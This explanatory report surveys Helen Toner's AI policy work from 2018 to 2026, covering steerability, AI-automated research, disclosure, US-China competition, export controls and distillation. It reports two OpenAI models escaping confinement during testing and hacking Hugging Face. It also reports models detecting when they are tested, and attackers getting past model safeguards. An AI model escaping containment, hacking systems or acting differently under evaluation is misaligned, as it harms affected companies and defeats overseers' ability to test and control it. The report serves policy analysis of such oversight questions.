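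The cyberattacks of 2026 point to another weakness, which is that attackers may not have to wait for a cheap copy of a frontier model. Companies can keep a model's weights secret and still sell access to it, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards can use the original. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reported that by October, AI companies had spent the year disclosing their own models' involvement in troubling attacks. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the leading companies were detecting and preventing misuse "with mixed success". Her proposed defenses would still help against such attacks, but when attackers can misuse a model as soon as it goes on sale, defenders have a buffer only if they start work before the release.

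### Dynamism, tools and steering

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (May 2025), Toner borrowed a distinction from a 1998 book by the writer Virginia Postrel, who contrasted "dynamists", who want an open-ended world of experiment and competition, with "stasists", who want someone to keep things stable and under control. Toner thinks AI safety itself is compatible with dynamism but that some of its advocates' favorite policies are stasist. Her examples are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some inventions might require constant worldwide surveillance, the hope that a single project will build AGI, and the 2023 push to make companies get a license before training frontier models. In August 2023 she had co-organized two workshops on licensing, which concluded that licensing was not feasible, at least then.

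A dynamist can support rules that help people act on what they know, criticize one another and make enforceable promises, including rules on transparency, whistleblower protection and independent audits. Toner also supports open models, with some "precautionary friction" before anyone openly releases a frontier model. Dynamists oppose making everyone follow a central plan, and they oppose letting one company or government gather enough power to impose one. But dynamism doesn't justify leaving AI alone, because an AI takeover, or a dictator with AI, would end the open future that dynamists want.

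Toner says she does not really have solutions, and her framework gives little help in the hardest case, where a technology could destroy civilization unless a central authority controlled it. A dynamist would then have to give up either safety or freedom. She thinks humanity would probably be doomed in that case anyway, but that most dangers are less absolute and depend on how society handles them.

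She has also questioned whether AI will remain just a tool. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is one and that people can and should stay in control of it. In a May 2025 talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Toner called this a very reasonable starting point, since almost all AI worked that way. But developers create a model by running an optimization process over data and then testing the result, rather than by assembling parts they understand. Some models had begun to detect when researchers were testing them, which could make the tests useless. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build systems that carry out long, complicated tasks with little supervision. She suggested that such systems might come to resemble markets or bureaucracies, which keep pushing toward certain results even though they are not minds.

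Researchers usually call the problem of getting AI to do what people want "alignment". Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*, argued that the core challenge is "steerability", and that whether people can steer an AI at all is a different question from where they should steer it. This distinction is useful for regulation because people who disagree about an AI's values can still agree that a company should not depend on a system it cannot steer.

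### AI that builds AI

Toner's 2024 testimony mentioned internal deployment, a company's use of its own models, as one item on a long list. By 2026 it was close to the center of her work. In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on using AI to do AI research, with participants from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported what they learned from it in *When AI Builds AI*.

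Frontier companies were already using their best models, often before release, to build better ones. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company was using internal tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models. The overall gain was less clear, and one study had found that AI tools could slow programmers down.

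Participants broadly agreed on why automation might be dangerous. People would understand less of the research, and they would have less time to respond to what came out of it. They disagreed about how far it would go, and Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- Explosion: each improvement helps AI make the next one. A 20% boost to productivity becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold.
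- Fizzle: AI does more and more of the research, but further improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
- Bottleneck: AI speeds up only some of the work. If it did nine tenths of the work instantly, the last tenth would still take as long as before, so research could go at most ten times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.
- Expanding pie: as AI takes over some tasks, researchers keep finding new ones that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

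The workshop also found that evidence might not settle the matter in time. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a basic limit, while those who expect fast progress see a software problem that engineers will soon fix. Toner and colleagues conclude that an explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

They still want better data, including how companies divide research spending between people and AI, how large a task employees hand over to AI, and how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one. They acknowledge that more data may not bring the two camps to agree. But the gap between internal and public models would be worth knowing whichever camp is right, because officials would then know what already exists. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* builds on CSET's findings and also recommends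 that companies disclose how they manage the risks of automated research.

Some people inside the companies have since become more certain. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They said the companies were close to fully automating this research.

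### Five kinds of disclosure

The Senate hearing in April 2026 was about Chinese theft of American technology, but Toner used part of her testimony to argue that companies must not use the fear of theft as an excuse for secrecy. She listed five kinds of information worth sharing:

- the results of tests of what models can do and what risks they pose
- the goals and rules that companies train their models to follow
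- each company's reasons for thinking its safety measures are good enough, sometimes called a safety case
- data on internal use of AI and on progress toward automating AI research
- reports from whistleblowers.

Companies could give test results on cyberattacks or biological weapons to the government alone. An auditor could review commercially sensitive material inside the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Toner also asked Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley.

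She told the senators that these five categories overlap very little with companies' trade secrets. That is convincing for safety cases and whistleblower reports, but less so for the automation of research. In *When AI Builds AI*, she and her co-authors had acknowledged that much of the information about AI use inside companies may be proprietary. Her scheme addresses this by having companies send such information to an auditor or the government, but they have more to lose from disclosing it than her testimony suggested.

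### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped confinement during internal testing and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later Toner wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), published in Fortune, that AI developers had long expected something like this and still did not know how to prevent it. For her, the hack was also a striking example of AI that did not behave like an ordinary tool.

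The White House had recently begun requiring, in practice, that companies test their most advanced models before releasing them widely. Toner objected that this testing ignores everything a company does with a model before its release. She proposed running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models inside each company. For the longer run, she suggested borrowing practices from other industries. Bank regulators keep "resident examiners" in the offices of large banks, biology laboratories must meet stricter containment standards when they handle more dangerous material, and several industries must report accidents so that others can learn from them.

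Quarterly tests would probably not have prevented this incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models. More tests could add to the danger if companies run them without adequate containment. Officials would have learned from quarterly tests how capable the unreleased model was, but perhaps too late. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told ABC News that companies now measure the time between model generations in weeks.

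Containment standards fit the incident best, though Toner presents them only as something to adapt later if AI keeps advancing. Resident examiners could have checked the test setup beforehand, but they would have needed the skill to spot the weakness and the authority to stop the test. Mandatory incident reporting would have changed little here, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both told the public voluntarily. It would matter more when a company would rather keep quiet. Toner wrote that no frontier-risk policy then in force would have required either company to alert the public or the government.

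Examiners and containment rules are also hard to reconcile with her support for dynamism, since they involve detailed supervision of how companies work. She can reply that they would apply to a handful of companies doing unusually dangerous work and leave everyone else free to experiment.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the signers included Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk, and the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits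 and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signers left open the possibility of turning its steps into law over time.

Trump said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. He has also argued that AI is driving economic growth and that unrestricted development is key to beating China. At a San Francisco technology festival the next week, ABC News met founders and investors who were delighted with the government's hands-off approach, which they expected to raise profits for companies building AI defense and security systems. A better argument for the accord is that it got rival companies to accept outside auditors without waiting for Congress, and gave Congress something to build on.

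Robinson called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they get. This is a serious problem for the audits in particular, because a company that decides what auditors may examine can withhold the most worrying material. In 2024 Toner had recommended legal audit requirements for some systems and a federal authority to license the auditors, and the accord includes neither.

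The board committees are also a weak safeguard. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive but could not keep him out after doing so. Under the accord, a committee of directors would evaluate the auditors' reports, and most of the companies' boards answer to shareholders.

None of the four steps protects employees who speak up. In the week after the signing, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and they wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". The states may not be able to fill these gaps, because Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking their AI regulations.

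## Toner on China's AI, 2018 to 2026

Before Trump returned to office, Toner was already answering his argument that the United States needs unrestricted AI development to beat China. She had been studying the Chinese industry since 2018, when she spent nine months in Beijing, a period she recalled in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*.

### Data, state direction and talent

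In June 2019 Toner testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. She questioned common claims that data, state direction and talent gave China an advantage in AI.

Data that helps with one AI task may be useless for another, which weakens the usual argument that a huge online population gives Chinese companies more to train on. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), Toner said that China was "unambiguously ahead" in AI for surveillance, because its government wanted the technology and the public could not push back. But footage from street cameras does little to improve a language model, and she thought it made little sense to look for a single leader in all of AI.

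State direction has a mixed record too. In an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, recorded in September 2025, Toner pointed out that China had made its chip industry a huge priority and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. She said the industry was already struggling before the United States restricted chip sales.

Some of CSET's earliest research looked at how much American technology depends on immigrants. Toner said they make up at least 30% or 40% of most groups of high-tech workers and sometimes well over half. China has a much larger population to draw on, but the United States could recruit from everywhere, including China. That advantage now looks weaker. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. Toner ranks deterring skilled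 immigrants and cutting science funding among the Trump administration's most damaging policies for American competitiveness.

The commission was more alarmed than Toner was. In November 2019 it warned that Chinese uses of AI could undermine American economic leadership and give China "an asymmetrical advantage in warfare", TechNode (2019) reported. It was still concerned about data in April 2026, when it held a hearing, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), on what it called China's strategy for "data dominance".

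### "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess"

In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that one danger of regulating AI was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". A few weeks later Toner, then on his board, argued against that idea in Foreign Affairs with the researchers Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) makes three main points about China and draws a conclusion about American policy.

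Chinese researchers had told Toner and her co-authors that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from a Beijing laboratory, had impressed foreign journalists because it had ten times as many parameters, or weights, as GPT-3. But WuDao combined several models, which inflated the count, and more parameters do not by themselves make a model better. The search company Baidu showed only recorded examples when it launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot.

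They then argue that China depended on other countries for chips and research. Of the Chinese language models they examined, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made chips. Chinese laboratories also relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research from abroad. The authors compare China to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did.

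Finally, they argue that Chinese developers already faced much heavier restrictions than American ones. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that his country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Developers had only crude ways to control what a model says, so making it avoid forbidden subjects also made it less useful. Rules in force since January 2023 required companies to "dispel rumors" that their products helped spread, and draft rules from April would have required developers to verify the truth of their training data.

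The authors conclude that the United States could regulate AI without giving up its lead. They recall that during the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed.

The point about regulation was probably the weakest. The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China* described companies pressing ahead with little concern about domestic rules. The final rules, issued in July 2023, softened the April draft's demand for accuracy and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. Censorship also matters less for a model that writes software than for a chatbot that discusses politics.

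The estimate of two to three years was informal, and even the co-authors did not always use it. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding put China's lag behind GPT-3 at one and a half to two years. But it is easy to exaggerate how much the estimate matters to the policy conclusion. The United States could adopt almost any rule and keep a three-year lead, but whether it kept a seven-month lead would depend on the rule. Reporting requirements and audits of the kind Toner recommends might delay a company by weeks, while a licensing system that held up training for a year could make it lose the lead. The slipstream argument helps her case only as long as Chinese companies are mostly following.

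### DeepSeek and the size of the gap

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. By Toner's count, OpenAI had released its first such model, o1, only three months earlier. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

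Toner told 80,000 Hours that R1 had surprised and impressed her, and that "two to three years" was "clearly not right anymore". She now put the gap at six to 12 months, and thought people who saw no gap were also wrong. The reasoning method was new and still needed little computing power, so o1 would probably be the easiest reasoning model to copy. OpenAI had previewed its successor, o3, in December 2024, and nine months later she knew of no Chinese model as good. She stood by the article's argument that fear of China was no reason to leave AI unregulated.

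On Clearer Thinking, she had also compared the competition to hiking through a snowy forest, where the person in front has to find the path and tramp down the snow, and those behind have an easier walk. This is a better comparison than two cars on a racetrack, where the one behind can overtake as soon as the leader hesitates, because it explains how China can stay close without being about to pass. But it explains little about what happens if Chinese developers learn to innovate too. By April 2026, Toner was telling senators that Chinese AI scientists were "genuinely innovative".

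Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier had come from the United States. This fits Toner's revised estimate well. The 14-month maximum suggests that her original estimate of two to three years was too long even in 2023, or at least that it became outdated almost immediately.

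The gap looks smaller on other measures. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and said the gap "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after the Chinese company Zhipu AI took first place in a ranking of models that carry out programming tasks, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

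In May 2026 Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, and found the best open models eight points behind on its index. That gap represented four months of progress and was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, even though eight points is only about 5% of GPT-5.2's score of about 152.

Chinese open-weight models are nonetheless strong competitors. A Mozilla report found that they were four months behind the American frontier and far cheaper to use, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Gul argues that China's strength is its dozens of capable laboratories, any of which might produce the next DeepSeek. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might widen to as much as nine months.

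Toner told ChinaTalk that free Chinese models were one of the biggest threats to American companies' market share, because businesses that adopt them no longer need to pay OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. She wants American companies to release open models roughly as good as the best Chinese ones. She also favors "precautionary friction" for frontier models, lasting perhaps six to 18 months.

### Export controls

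CSET's early research contributed to American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Toner is much more confident about the controls on equipment than those on chips. She judges a control by what the other country will do if it can't buy the product. A ban on selling light bulbs would be pointless, since anyone can make them, but only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Without these machines, China has trouble building its own supply chain and stays dependent on American chips. She thinks the government has enforced the equipment controls poorly because the argument over chips has taken so much attention.

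Toner complains that officials keep changing the purpose of the chip controls. They first cited China's military and its human rights abuses, although drones and facial recognition mostly do not need huge data centers. Then they said the goal was to prevent China from building very advanced AI, which Toner finds the most sensible goal. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market, so selling chips to China counted as a success. She described the result as "almost rug pulling".

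On December 8, 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 was more powerful than anything China could get at home. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a rule followed in January, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

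On April 22, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had not sold China a single H200 chip because Beijing had not let companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The same day, Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee that controlling access to chips and computing power was "really the best lever we have" and that she was encouraged by how few of the chips had been sold, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin.

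In 2025 Toner thought Beijing might be refusing Nvidia chips mostly as a bargaining position. Beijing kept refusing after Trump approved a better chip, which makes that less likely, though it could have been holding out for something better still. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by the CSET student analysts Wang and Delach, traces the debate among Chinese commentators over whether to buy H200s for faster progress or avoid them for the sake of independence.

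The main argument against the controls is that they push China to build its own industry. Toner calls this an empirical question and says she has not seen a good answer to it. China met 41% of its own demand for AI chips in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020, according to Eye on China. But David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Both figures can be true, because China can meet a growing share of its own demand and still be badly short of chips.

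Feith therefore wants to keep the controls. In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, also from Hudson, Hsu thinks that withholding individual chips now matters less than power supply and the speed of building data centers. Toner's position is closer to Feith's, though she has expressed more uncertainty about the drawbacks.

### Data centers in the Gulf

Toner asked the same question about the goals of American plans for data centers in the Gulf. The largest is a campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that will eventually use five gigawatts of power. OpenAI is the main customer and co-operator of its first phase, Stargate UAE, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. OpenAI promoted the deal as an advance for "democratic AI rails". In June 2025 Toner responded with an essay titled "Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for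 democracy, actually".

She sees a benefit in the trade, since the United States has chips but struggles to get permits and electricity, while the Gulf states have land and energy. She thought a data center there might have few drawbacks if an American company fully controlled it, as the US military controls its bases in the region. She worries about deals that give the host government chips or access to them. The UAE bans political parties, scores 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's index, and has close ties to China. Some of the companies making these deals believe computing power will decide how powerful countries are. If they are right, they would be giving a lot of computing power to a royal family whose priority is staying in power.

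Supporters of the deals say that China would otherwise supply the Gulf. Toner answers that China cannot meet its own demand and could not possibly match hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips. Her argument is persuasive for the very large projects, but less so for a government that wants a modest system and a cheap open model. She says herself that many foreign customers want help with particular uses more than they want the most powerful chips.

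### Distillation

Chinese companies can also gain from American computing power without buying chips, through distillation. A developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Google researchers developed the original method in 2015, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Today distillation often just means prompting one model to produce training data for another.

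Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with Claude. It judged these to be attempts at distillation, which broke its terms of service because the companies were training competing models.

Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the evidence of distillation campaigns was strong, but she thought it unlikely that distillation was the only or even the main reason Chinese companies kept up. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it cannot copy a whole model. Someone who steals the model's weights gets the complete model the developer paid to train, in a file of perhaps several terabytes. An important research idea may be only a sentence long, and an employee can remember it after leaving the company.

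She also gave recent examples of other kinds of theft. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets that included details of the company's AI chips. Two weeks before the hearing, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. Toner wanted better security generally, and she wanted the Justice Department to make clear that AI companies could share information about attacks without breaking antitrust law. She warned against measures aimed only at distillation because they could block legitimate customers or take staff away from detecting cyberattacks.

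Six weeks later CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) called the practice "a significant strategic threat". CNAS argues that it gets around the defenses companies have built to protect their model weights, and that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distill them from that developer. It also saves Chinese companies' scarce computing power. MiniMax, which used the method, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

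CNAS's argument rests partly on the volume of data. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in a stage of R1's training where the model learned to imitate good answers. CNAS says the extracted data would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies. But an equal split would give each company about eight to 21 times as much.

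The behavior of these companies is good evidence that distillation is worthwhile for them, but it does not show how far behind they would be without it. CNAS concedes that nobody can measure this directly, since that would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Toner and CNAS therefore disagree less about the facts than about how much to do before knowing more. Both want clearer antitrust guidance and more help from intelligence agencies, but CNAS also wants sanctions on the intermediaries that resell access to American models and, if distillation continues, on the Chinese developers themselves.

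Sanctions on foreign companies would mostly avoid Toner's worry about ordinary customers, but a determined competitor would, as she pointed out, still have other ways to get access. By November, Ahmed was listing a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. The crackdown coincided with export controls and problems with Chinese chips, so a wider gap would not show which mattered most.

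### The race and the talks

Toner accepts that the United States and China are competing on AI, but she objects to calling it a race. A race has a finish line, and coming second is worth nothing. AI would fit this description if the first country to build a self-improving system gained a permanent lead. She told 80,000 Hours that this was possible but far from clear, and that treating it as certain made risky shortcuts look justified. She also thinks American companies cannot yet stop China from stealing their best models, which makes it less useful to build them first, although China would still have less computing power to run them.

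Toner told ChinaTalk that the AI industry used competition with China to argue for everything from faster data center permits to avoiding regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a similar account of technology leaders and investors. Toner adds that the national security establishment had organized itself around China by about 2018, before most of it cared about AI. Washington was therefore already receptive to the industry's argument.

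It is harder to say whether China is racing toward AGI, partly because Chinese uses the same word for AGI and for ordinary general-purpose AI. China's government promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and other sectors through a plan called "AI Plus", and CSET's China specialists say it is also pursuing AGI. Toner thinks DeepSeek is fully committed to AGI, but she has not seen evidence that China's leaders are. Her case against the race is weakest if AI can automate AI research, which she and her colleagues said in 2026 that nobody could rule out.

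In July 2025 Toner went to Shanghai for the World AI Conference, her first visit in years. She came to think that the United States and China lacked serious talks on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because they had not agreed on what the problem was. Even the Chinese organizers of one discussion she attended were divided over whether to focus on superintelligence. At official talks in Geneva in 2024, the United States had sent AI experts and China had sent specialists in dealing with Americans. American diplomats also remembered 2015, when Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would stop stealing companies' secrets. By most accounts, the theft resumed within months.

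Toner had therefore been pessimistic about binding treaties. She put more hope in conversations between technical experts and in each country explaining its own safety practices. Axios reported that in September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. This went further than she had thought they were ready to go a year earlier. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, it is hard to know what either side promised or how the other would notice a breach.
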